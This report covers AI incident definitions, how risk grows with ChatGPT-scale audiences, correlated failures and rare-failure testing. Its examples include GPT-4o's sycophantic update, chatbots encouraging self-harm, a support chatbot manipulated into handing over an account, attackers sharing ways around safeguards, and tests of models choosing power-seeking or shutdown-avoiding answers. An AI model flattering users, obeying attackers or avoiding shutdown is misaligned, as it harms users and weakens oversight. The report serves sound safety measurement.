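# Serious safety incidents in widely deployed AI models: how risk grows with the number of users, and how incidents are reported and handled

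## What counts as an incident, and how many people one model reaches

AI incidents are events in which an AI system harms people, property or the environment. Researchers, regulators and companies collect reports of them to find the cause and prevent a repeat, as airlines and hospitals do with their own failures. The large consumer models reach more people than most other AI systems. By late 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had more than a billion users a week. With that many users, a fault that occurs in one conversation in a million affects somebody every day, and one change to the model can reach every user within days.

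Judging the safety of such a product requires knowing how much harm it has caused and how much use led to that harm. Both are harder to find out than they seem, and the amount of harm depends on what counts as an incident.

### Two definitions

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that started as a spreadsheet in 2018, chose the word "incident" over several alternatives. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), its slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, explains the choice. "Accident" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm, and "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not describe events. "Incident" covers both a chatbot that fails and a working chatbot used for fraud.

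The narrower of the two common definitions comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to someone's health, including mental health
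- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Use includes misuse, but an event counts as an incident only if harm occurred. If harm was only possible, the OECD calls the event a hazard, a category that includes near misses.

The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated", so an event can qualify even if no harm occurred. "Alleged" means that the editors record what a source reports without judging whether it is true. "Implicated" means that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI.

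In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. This is an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's, because nobody lost anything. If the victim was badly shaken, the OECD's definition might also make it an incident, since it includes psychological harm. If the transfer had gone through, it would be an incident under both.

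For an event to count as near harm, the guide also requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose built-in filter blocks a dangerous answer has caused no incident, however close the answer came to reaching the user. Such events are recorded only in company logs.

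Analysts sorted 100 entries in the AI Incident Database by outcome. In 41 the system caused harm, 15 were near misses, and in 44 the analysts could not tell. Counting only actual harm would therefore exclude at least 15 of the 100 entries, and possibly as many as 59. Google, Amazon and Tesla appear most often in the sample, so the proportions may not apply to chatbots.

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports no consensus as of July 2025 and includes near misses in its own working definition. Legislators have mostly defined narrower categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while California's "critical safety incident" also includes some deception by a model before anyone is hurt.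 From here on, this report uses "incident" in the OECD's sense and "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. A serious incident is one grave enough to trigger a legal duty or an emergency response.

### Entries, harms and exposure

Even with a fixed definition, the number of entries in a database is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database files all reports about one event under a single incident number. It had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026, and its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September. Many of the entries on its front page that month concerned one victim each. In one case, an AI note-taker had written a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's medical record.

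Other entries stand for thousands of people, so estimates of harm depend heavily on which entries are counted. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all from two entries that summarised behaviour across whole platforms. The OECD's monitor, which also works from news reports, returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and summaries, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

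Mengesha and colleagues define *exposure* as the opportunity for harm to occur. One can count it in users, conversations or completed tasks. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. For example, twenty incidents in ten million conversations is a rate of two per million. If the number of conversations doubles and the rate stays the same, the number of incidents also doubles, even though the product has become no more dangerous to any one person using it.

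Counts of weekly users don't measure how much each person uses a model. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays and someone who confides in a chatbot for hours every night each count as one weekly user, but their exposure to harmful replies is very different.

### Three kinds of large-scale harm

A model with a huge audience can do harm through one grave event. On 1 October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich, and prosecutors say he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Very few people plan such attacks, but there will be some among hundreds of millions of users, and more as the audience grows. The OECD places the "AI disaster" at the extreme end of this category. This is a serious incident that disrupts the life of a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

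Suicide and self-harm incidents involve **many separate harms to individuals**. Between 2024 and 2026, news outlets reported the deaths of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. From outside, each death looks like a private tragedy, and only the company can see how many similar conversations are going on. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That share measures how many people come to the chatbot in danger, not how many the chatbot made worse.

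Counting rules are poorly suited to harm from one model that is spread over many people. Sidhu and colleagues list whether such harm is one incident or many as an open problem. The AI Incident Database can file a repetition as a "variant", meaning a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Perset and Aranda allow small incidents to add up to a serious one, but leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

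A model can also do **a small harm to nearly everyone**. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Most people probably got just a few bad answers. The total harm across hundreds of millions of users could be large or close to nothing, and incident reports won't show which, because hardly anyone reports being flattered. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to leave out ordinary inconvenience and wrong answers that nobody relied on. That rule is sensible for a collection of events, but it excludes nearly all harm of this sort. Mengesha and colleagues find the same bias in news-based databases generally, which favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. They recommend surveys and company data for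 harms that are too widespread or too private to report.

A single fault can have all of these effects at once. For example, a model that flatters every user slightly may also agree with the rare user for whom agreement is dangerous.

### Why one change reaches everyone

A language model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. Because training is expensive and the weights can be copied for almost nothing, a company trains one model, loads identical copies onto thousands of servers and sends each message to whichever server has capacity. Users on different continents therefore get their answers from the same weights. Their answers to the same question differ because of the surrounding text (the earlier conversation, saved preferences) and a little deliberate randomness.

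The company can change what every user gets by replacing the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This is the most thorough change and the hardest to predict, because further training aimed at one behavior can alter others.

It can also edit the *system prompt*, written instructions that it places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. This needs no training, and changing one sentence may alter the next answer every user gets. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt.

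Finally, the model's *permissions* determine what it may do besides write, such as search the web, run code, read someone's mail, or change an account. Wider permissions can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a customer-support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into transferring control of an account. A harmless chatbot might have exactly the same weights and prompt.

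All of these changes can take effect without users installing anything or even noticing. Engineers call a fault that hits many users together, because they all depend on the same model or setting, a *common-cause failure*. Failures then don't average out across users as they would if each user's system failed independently. The company can also fix the fault faster, because it can restore the old version for everyone by the same route.

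There are exceptions, because large products run several models side by side and some users pick one other than the default. Developers also have no central control over copies of models with openly published weights. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it with its faults, even if the developer later releases a fix.

### The growth in users

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to published estimates that Mengesha and colleagues gathered. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and close to 700 million in early August (quoted in Willison, 2025).

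ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, as CTV News reported, and had passed 1 billion by 31 August, when OpenAI published *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It had 1.2 billion in early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an article in the newsletter Big Technology. A month later DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying Bloomberg, reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. This total is between eight and nine times the audience of January 2024.

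Google's Gemini app is ChatGPT's nearest rival. It had 750 million users in February 2026 and 950 million in the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*. In October, the chief executive of Google's parent company announced 1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) shows that these are monthly figures, so they aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones. Someone who opens the app once a month is counted in every monthly total but not in most weekly totals.

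User counts also don't show how much each person uses a model. According to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*, ChatGPT received about 1 billion prompts a day in December 2024 and 2.5 billion by mid-2025. Based on the nearest user counts, each weekly user sent roughly 23 prompts a week at first and 25 later, so most of the increase came from new users. Over longer periods, however, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use the product more often and for more kinds of task. Exposure has therefore probably grown somewhat faster than the number of users.

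A model can reach more people than use any one product containing it. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, and OpenAI says more than two million businesses use its models.

Five cases show that the number of people a product reaches can differ greatly from the number it harms. Mengesha and colleagues provide the figures for Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and for conversations about suicide.

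| Date | Product | Reach | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Character.AI | 28 million monthly users in 2024, 45 million in 2025 | Suicides and mental health problems among teenagers, over which families sued |
| 1 October 2024 | ChatGPT | One user | Serious injuries to three small boys in a knife attack he reportedly planned with it |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o update) | About 500 million weekly users | Flattering and far too agreeable answers |
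| October 2025 (date of disclosure) | ChatGPT | About 0.15% of weekly users | Conversations with signs of suicidal planning, some of which the model handled badly |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Grok on X | Users of X and the people in their photos | Sexualised images of real people without their consent |

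## Estimating how many incidents a given number of users will produce

### Exposure times rate

A product's reach is only half of a forecast. The other half is the incident rate. If n is the exposure, counted here in conversations, and p is the rate per conversation, then

expected incidents = n × p

The expected number of incidents is a long-run average, so it can be a fraction. If p is one in ten million, a product with a million conversations a day would average 0.1 incidents a day, or about one every ten days. At a billion conversations a day, the average would be 100 incidents a day. A billion is a realistic round number for ChatGPT, which handles at least 2.5 billion messages a day, since most conversations contain several messages.

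The chance of at least one incident is one minus the chance that every conversation goes well:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the smaller product, the chance of at least one incident is about 9.5% on a given day, 63% over ten days and 95% over a month. An average of one incident every ten days therefore leaves more than a one-in-three chance that any particular ten days pass without one. A test of a million conversations before release would also have only a 9.5% chance of finding the fault. For the larger product, the chance of a day without an incident is effectively zero. The company with the smaller product could reasonably treat each case as a freak event, while the company with the larger one needs a permanent team to handle the same failure in the same model.

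The first formula holds whenever p is the right average. The second also requires conversations to fail independently, which they often don't.

Estimating p is difficult because p combines the chances that a risky situation arises, that the model handles it badly, and that someone is harmed as a result. Published figures often cover only part of this. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations. That is a rate of 60%, but only among conversations that were already risky. Applying it to all conversations would overstate the total at least several hundredfold.

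Even for risky conversations, 60% is probably too high, because it comes from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, and ordinary ones are presumably easier to handle. The estimate also counts bad replies, which don't always lead to injury, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

### From incidents to cost

Two faults with the same number of incidents per day can do very different amounts of damage. A rough measure of the total is

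cost = incidents per day × people affected per incident × severity × days until the fault is gone

Incidents can harm people who are not users, such as the people in the photos when Grok produced sexualised images of real people. The total number of incidents depends as much on how long a fault lasts as on the daily rate. At 100 incidents a day, a fault that lasts four days causes 400 incidents, and one that lasts two months causes about 6,000.

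Severity is the least objective of the four. If a fault wastes five minutes in one conversation out of a thousand, then at a billion conversations a day, a million people lose a total of about 83,000 hours every day. Whether that is worse than one serious injury is a value judgement. A company that adds up its incidents without weighting them makes that judgement by default, because it counts them all as equally severe.

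*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Its examples run from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. More capable systems may be the reason, but more users would produce the same pattern even if the model had not changed, because the worst of a billion conversations will usually be worse than the worst of a million.

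Multiplying averages can also give too low an estimate, because the factors can rise together. Suppose half of all faults cause 10 incidents a day and last one day, and the other half cause 190 a day and last 19 days. Multiplying the averages, 100 incidents a day and 10 days, gives 1,000 incidents per fault. The true average is 1,810, because the faults that cause the most incidents each day also last longest.

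*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a reason to expect this with deliberate attacks. A single attack on an AI agent can make harmful actions more likely, suppress the warning signs, and gain access to more systems. Banks call a similar pattern wrong-way risk, in which a borrower tends to owe the most when it is least able to pay. The argument for agents is theoretical, but it affects any estimate that multiplies a typical rate by a typical duration.

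### When failures arrive together

So far, the forecast of 100 incidents a day is based on the assumption that conversations are independent. A common-cause failure can produce the same average number of incidents with a very different pattern from day to day.

Suppose two products each have a billion conversations a day. In the first, every conversation has a one in ten million chance of failing, independently of the others. The second has a one in a thousand chance each day of a bad update, which causes one conversation in ten thousand to fail that day. On all other days, it has no failures. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the company always restores the old version by the next morning.

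| | Independent failures | Common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per day | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation per day | 10 | About 3,160 |
| Incidents on a bad day | Rarely more than 130 | About 100,000 |
| Chance of a day with no incidents | Effectively zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year with no incidents | Effectively zero | 69% |

The standard deviation measures how far the count typically strays from its average. Its square, the variance, is 100,000 times greater for the second product. If ρ is the correlation between failures in any two conversations, the general formula is

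variance of the total = n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

When failures are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is almost exactly n × p. In the second product, ρ is only about 0.0001, which would be hard to detect by comparing pairs of conversations. But because ρ is multiplied by a billion conversations, it determines nearly all of the variance, so the daily total can be very unpredictable even when any two conversations are almost unrelated.

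A company can plan for the first product, which will have about 36,500 incidents a year and only about 600 more in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The second product has the same yearly average, but its one-in-a-thousand bad year brings about 300,000 incidents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* calls the average *expected harm* and the gap between the average and such an extreme *unexpected harm*, terms it takes from banking. Banks hold capital against unexpected losses. According to the paper, the equivalent for AI agents is containment, meaning limits on how far a failure can spread, but only prevention works against irreversible harm.

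A good record is weak evidence of safety for the second product. The chance of three years without a bad day is 33% if bad updates come on one day in 1,000, and 90% if they come on one day in 10,000. Three good years are therefore not enough to tell which rate is true, even though the second is a tenth of the first.

Insurers face the same difficulty, because one faulty model can cause claims from many customers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions for insuring a risk, because an insurer relies on losses averaging out across its customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses from one upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion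 dollar risks emerge*. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not events that could cause widespread incidents at the same time.

The mathematics for such risks already exists. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing software subscriptions, lists several standard methods. One is the *probable maximum loss*, an estimate of total losses in a severe case. Another is the *copula*, a function that links separate risks so that their extreme losses tend to coincide. According to the paper, the open problem is how to calibrate the model, or choose its numbers, when few shared failures have happened.

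### Would several models be safer than one?

Dividing users among several companies reduces the variance in the number of incidents if the companies' models fail at different times. Suppose four companies share the billion conversations equally, and each has the same chance of a bad update as before. The average stays at 100 incidents a day, and the standard deviation halves. The chance of at least one bad update in a year rises from 31% to 77%, but each one causes about 25,000 incidents instead of 100,000.

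This works only for faults that the companies do not share. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not affect users of other companies' chatbots. But faults from similar training data or methods may appear in every company's model. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm, or on several very similar ones, *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

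Several experiments have found that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results, 71 on another and 20 on a task with job applicants' CVs. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and the more accurate models did so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives as typical among human forecasters.

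A second opinion from another model is therefore less useful than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

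It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from shared flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard, so many models would miss them even if their makers had nothing in common. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. This matters for finding the cause but matters less to a user, because a second chatbot that fails in the same conversation gives no protection, whatever the reason.

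A bigger limitation is that these tests measured wrong answers to exam and forecasting questions, not dangerous replies to people in distress or harmful actions by agents. They support the claim that different companies' models can share weaknesses, but they can't give the value of ρ for serious incidents.

Ross, So and colleagues came closer to measuring what shared behaviour does to a whole system. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value explained. They then looked at how far the remainder varied together. For N models with average correlation ρ and individual variance σ²,

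variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't, so it sets a minimum for the variance. In the experiment this minimum was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

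The same researchers then simulated a market and found that correlation could improve or worsen pricing. When traders saw accurate information, replacing random traders with AI models brought prices closer to true value. In another version, every model received eight comments saying that the estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. A common-cause failure can therefore come from outside the company, without any change to the model. Something similar may happen when many chatbots that search the web read the same false page, though the simulation did not test this.

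Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that buying AI services from several vendors does not diversify the risk from a base model they all use.

The dispute over monoculture began with decisions such as hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer and no sudden shock occurs. Employers who share a ranking all misjudge the same applicants, some of whom might have been hired elsewhere if employers had used separate methods. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude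 that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They doubt that it makes a person more likely to be rejected by every decision-maker, and find that considerations of people's agency count both for and against it. Their argument concerns routine decisions about people, so it gives little reassurance about a sudden shock such as a bad update.

### The users who carry most of the risk

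A single rate p also hides differences between people. If group i accounts for a share wᵢ of all conversations and has its own rate pᵢ, the overall rate is the weighted sum

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose that 1% of conversations involve people who are vulnerable to a particular failure, and that the failure occurs in one in 125,000 of those conversations and one in 50 million of the others. The overall rate is still almost exactly one in ten million, so a billion conversations a day lead to about 100 incidents, but 80 of them occur in the 1% of conversations that involve vulnerable people.

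The vulnerable group may be an even smaller share of users. If its members have five conversations a day and everyone else has one, they make up only about 0.2% of users. Over a year, each of them has about a one in 70 chance of an incident, compared with about one in 137,000 for an ordinary user, so the product's overall rate does not describe the risk to either group.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how safety work can prevent more incidents by focusing on the vulnerable group. Halving the rate for ordinary users would lower the daily total from 100 incidents to 90, while halving the vulnerable group's rate would lower it to 60. A forecast can also go wrong when the mix of users changes. If the vulnerable group doubled in size, total conversations would rise by only 1%, but incidents would rise by 80%.

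Audiences change as they grow. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT's user numbers had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia, and that most active users now mainly used languages other than English. An incident rate measured on an earlier, more English-speaking audience may not apply to the new users, although neither change shows that they are at greater risk.

OpenAI's figures also leave out users under 18. In their estimate, Mengesha and colleagues treat conversations alike regardless of the user's age and apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. They warn that this may hide differences between groups. Character.AI, for example, is popular with teenagers.

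AI systems that share components can also fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested this and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike across systems, with a generally stronger effect for individuals than for demographic groups. Results for systems built on a shared foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises related work on matching markets, such as those between applicants and employers, where a shared algorithm made outcomes more variable, especially for high-risk individuals. None of this research studied chatbots, but if the same holds for them, a vulnerable user who switches products may still face much of the same risk.

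### Do incidents grow in proportion to users?

If the rate or people's habits change, incidents need not grow in proportion to users. A more general formula is

incidents ∝ Uᵇ

where U is the number of users. Growth is proportional if b is 1, faster if b is greater and slower if b is smaller. Small differences matter over a large range. Over ChatGPT's 8.6-fold growth since January 2024, incidents would have risen about 13-fold with b at 1.2, and less than six-fold with b at 0.8.

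The best-measured reason for incidents to grow faster than the number of users is that people use the product more as they get used to it. In OpenAI's sample of new accounts, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at first. If the risk per message stays the same, their average daily risk also rises by 50%. Rapid user growth can hide this increase for a while because new users lower the average number of messages per user, so the increase may become more visible once growth slows.

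OpenAI said that people use its models "more deeply" as they gain confidence, CTV News reported. If confident users also check answers less often, a mistake is more likely to do damage and p rises too. Message counts don't capture this because they don't measure how heavily users rely on the answers.

New uses of a model may lead to new kinds of failure. OpenAI sorted tasks into 53 categories and found that, after six months, users had tried twice as many categories as at the start. This count is cumulative, so it includes tasks that someone tried once and never repeated. It is good evidence that people explore, but weaker evidence that their daily use becomes more varied, and it doesn't measure how risky the additional tasks are.

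The claim that more users bring more attackers rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. A product with more users offers more accounts to steal and more people to deceive, so it may attract a larger share of the world's attackers as well as a larger number. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this is hard to test because attackers do not declare themselves and failed attacks go unreported, so nobody knows how many attempts there were. Their method could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

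Successful attacks can also grow faster than the number of attackers if attackers share their methods. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance per month of finding a way around the model's safeguards. If they all keep their methods secret, doubling the number of attackers doubles the expected number who succeed. If they publish their methods, all of them can use whatever any one of them finds. Ten attackers then have about a 10% chance of finding a method in a given month, and because all ten can use it, an average of about one succeeds. A thousand attackers are almost certain to find a method that all thousand can use, so a hundred times as many attackers produce about a thousand times as many successes.

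That acceleration stops once a working method is nearly always available. From then on, doubling the number of attackers only doubles the number of successful attacks. The largest chatbots may already have reached that point. If so, how quickly the company blocks each new method matters most.

Shared information can also make incidents grow more slowly than the number of users. Suppose a company needs 50 reports to recognise a fault, victims report one incident in ten, and a repair takes three days. The company will learn of the fault after about 500 incidents, however many users it has. A product with 100 incidents a day reaches that point in five days and has 300 more incidents during the repair, for a total of 800. A product with one thousandth of the exposure has one incident every ten days, so the company would need almost 14 years to collect enough reports. After one year, the smaller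 product would have had about 37 incidents, and the larger one about 22 times as many.

This advantage depends on victims noticing the harm and reporting it. It disappears for a fault like flattery, which hardly anyone reports. It also doesn't help when the harm is done before the first report arrives, such as when a bad update affects 100,000 people in an afternoon.

A bigger company can also spread the cost of safety work over more users. If revenue grows in proportion to the number of users, a company with ten times the users can afford ten times the safety staff, and each fault they find and fix protects every user. Companies may not actually hire at that pace, however.

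Central control is the strongest reason to expect slower growth. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that every insurer that adopts a corrected model can benefit from the correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares driverless cars with deepfake tools. After one of its cars killed someone in 2018, Uber could suspend all its autonomous driving at once. Programmers had copied popular deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority could act, and nobody could recall the copies. In the paper's model, the risk from deepfakes remained high for all 43 months after a jump in March 2022. A chatbot on a company's own servers is like the driverless cars in this respect, while a model with openly published weights is like the deepfake tools.

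There is little direct evidence about how incidents grow with the number of users. Abraham and colleagues found that reported driverless-car incidents in California stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per million miles fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbot conversations involving a risk of self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025, while bad replies rose only 1.7-fold because newer models handled such conversations better. This fits the case that incidents grow more slowly than the number of users. But the estimate assumes that the same share of users, 0.15%, had such conversations each week in both years, so it cannot be used to tell whether heavier reliance or a changing audience made them more common among users.

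## Testing before release for failures too rare to see

Before release, a company must estimate the incident rate from tests. Tests are good at finding common failures, but a test of affordable size will usually contain no examples of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a company runs n test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*:

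upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / n (with 95% confidence)

If a model gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would mean 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 conversations are too few to show that. To lower the upper limit to one in ten million, the company needs about 30 million test conversations with no failures, or about 47 million with one.

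Even a good model will probably fail a test that large. A model that fails once in ten million conversations would average three failures in 30 million, and would have only a 5% chance of having none. To have a 90% chance of having none, it would need a failure rate of about one in 285 million. An automated grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 would also raise about 3,000 false alarms, making the few real failures hard to find.

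Drug regulators require the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Analysts can also apply the rule to subgroups, but the upper limits are higher. If 1% of 10,000 test conversations involve vulnerable people, only 100 conversations measure the risk to that group, so its upper limit is 3%.

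Most public sets of test prompts are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts could still have a harmful reply rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, which lowers that limit to 0.14%. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, a model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of showing no failures.

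These limits apply only to harmful requests, not to all conversations, so they are less alarming than they look. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such a request, a failure rate of 0.57% would produce about 570 failures per billion conversations. A company can therefore learn a lot about the total number of failures from a small test of risky situations, if it knows how common those situations are and the test prompts resemble what users write.

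The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, so a hundred attempts at one task cannot be counted as a hundred independent conversations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some of developers' published results count tasks, while others count repeated attempts at one task. It adds that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no failures unless the developer states the number of tests and how the result was rounded. A failure rate rounded to 0.0% could be almost 0.05%, which is nearly 500,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day.

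### Forecasting from near failures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small models with openly published weights on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it replied once to each. With 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

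*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also used repeated sampling. It found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures at scale.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near failures to make forecasts. It defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries but much larger for a few. A released model receives far more queries than a test contains, so it will probably receive some that are riskier than any in the test.

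To forecast how much riskier, the researchers estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. This is roughly the riskiest query to expect among n. They found that it often grows in a regular way. If Q(n) is written as 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in n reduces k by about the same proportion. In this invented example, k falls by a quarter each time:

| Number of queries | k | How often the riskiest query produces the behaviour |
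|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | Once in 100 million replies |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | Once in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | Once in 32,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | Once in 340 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 1.1 | Once in 12 |

A company that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failures, but the elicitation probabilities would still have shown the risk.

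The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and expect the highest scores to lie close to a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

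They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line until the share is 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. They then forecast the risk of the single worst query, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure among n replies. The last forecast uses the formula from the previous section, with a separate rate for each query.

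In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been far larger.

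A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model. The two methods' errors differed most when estimating the share of queries above a threshold, at about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and between 3.3 and 4.0 for the simpler one.

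Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic check, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment with 100,000 system prompts, the researchers forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

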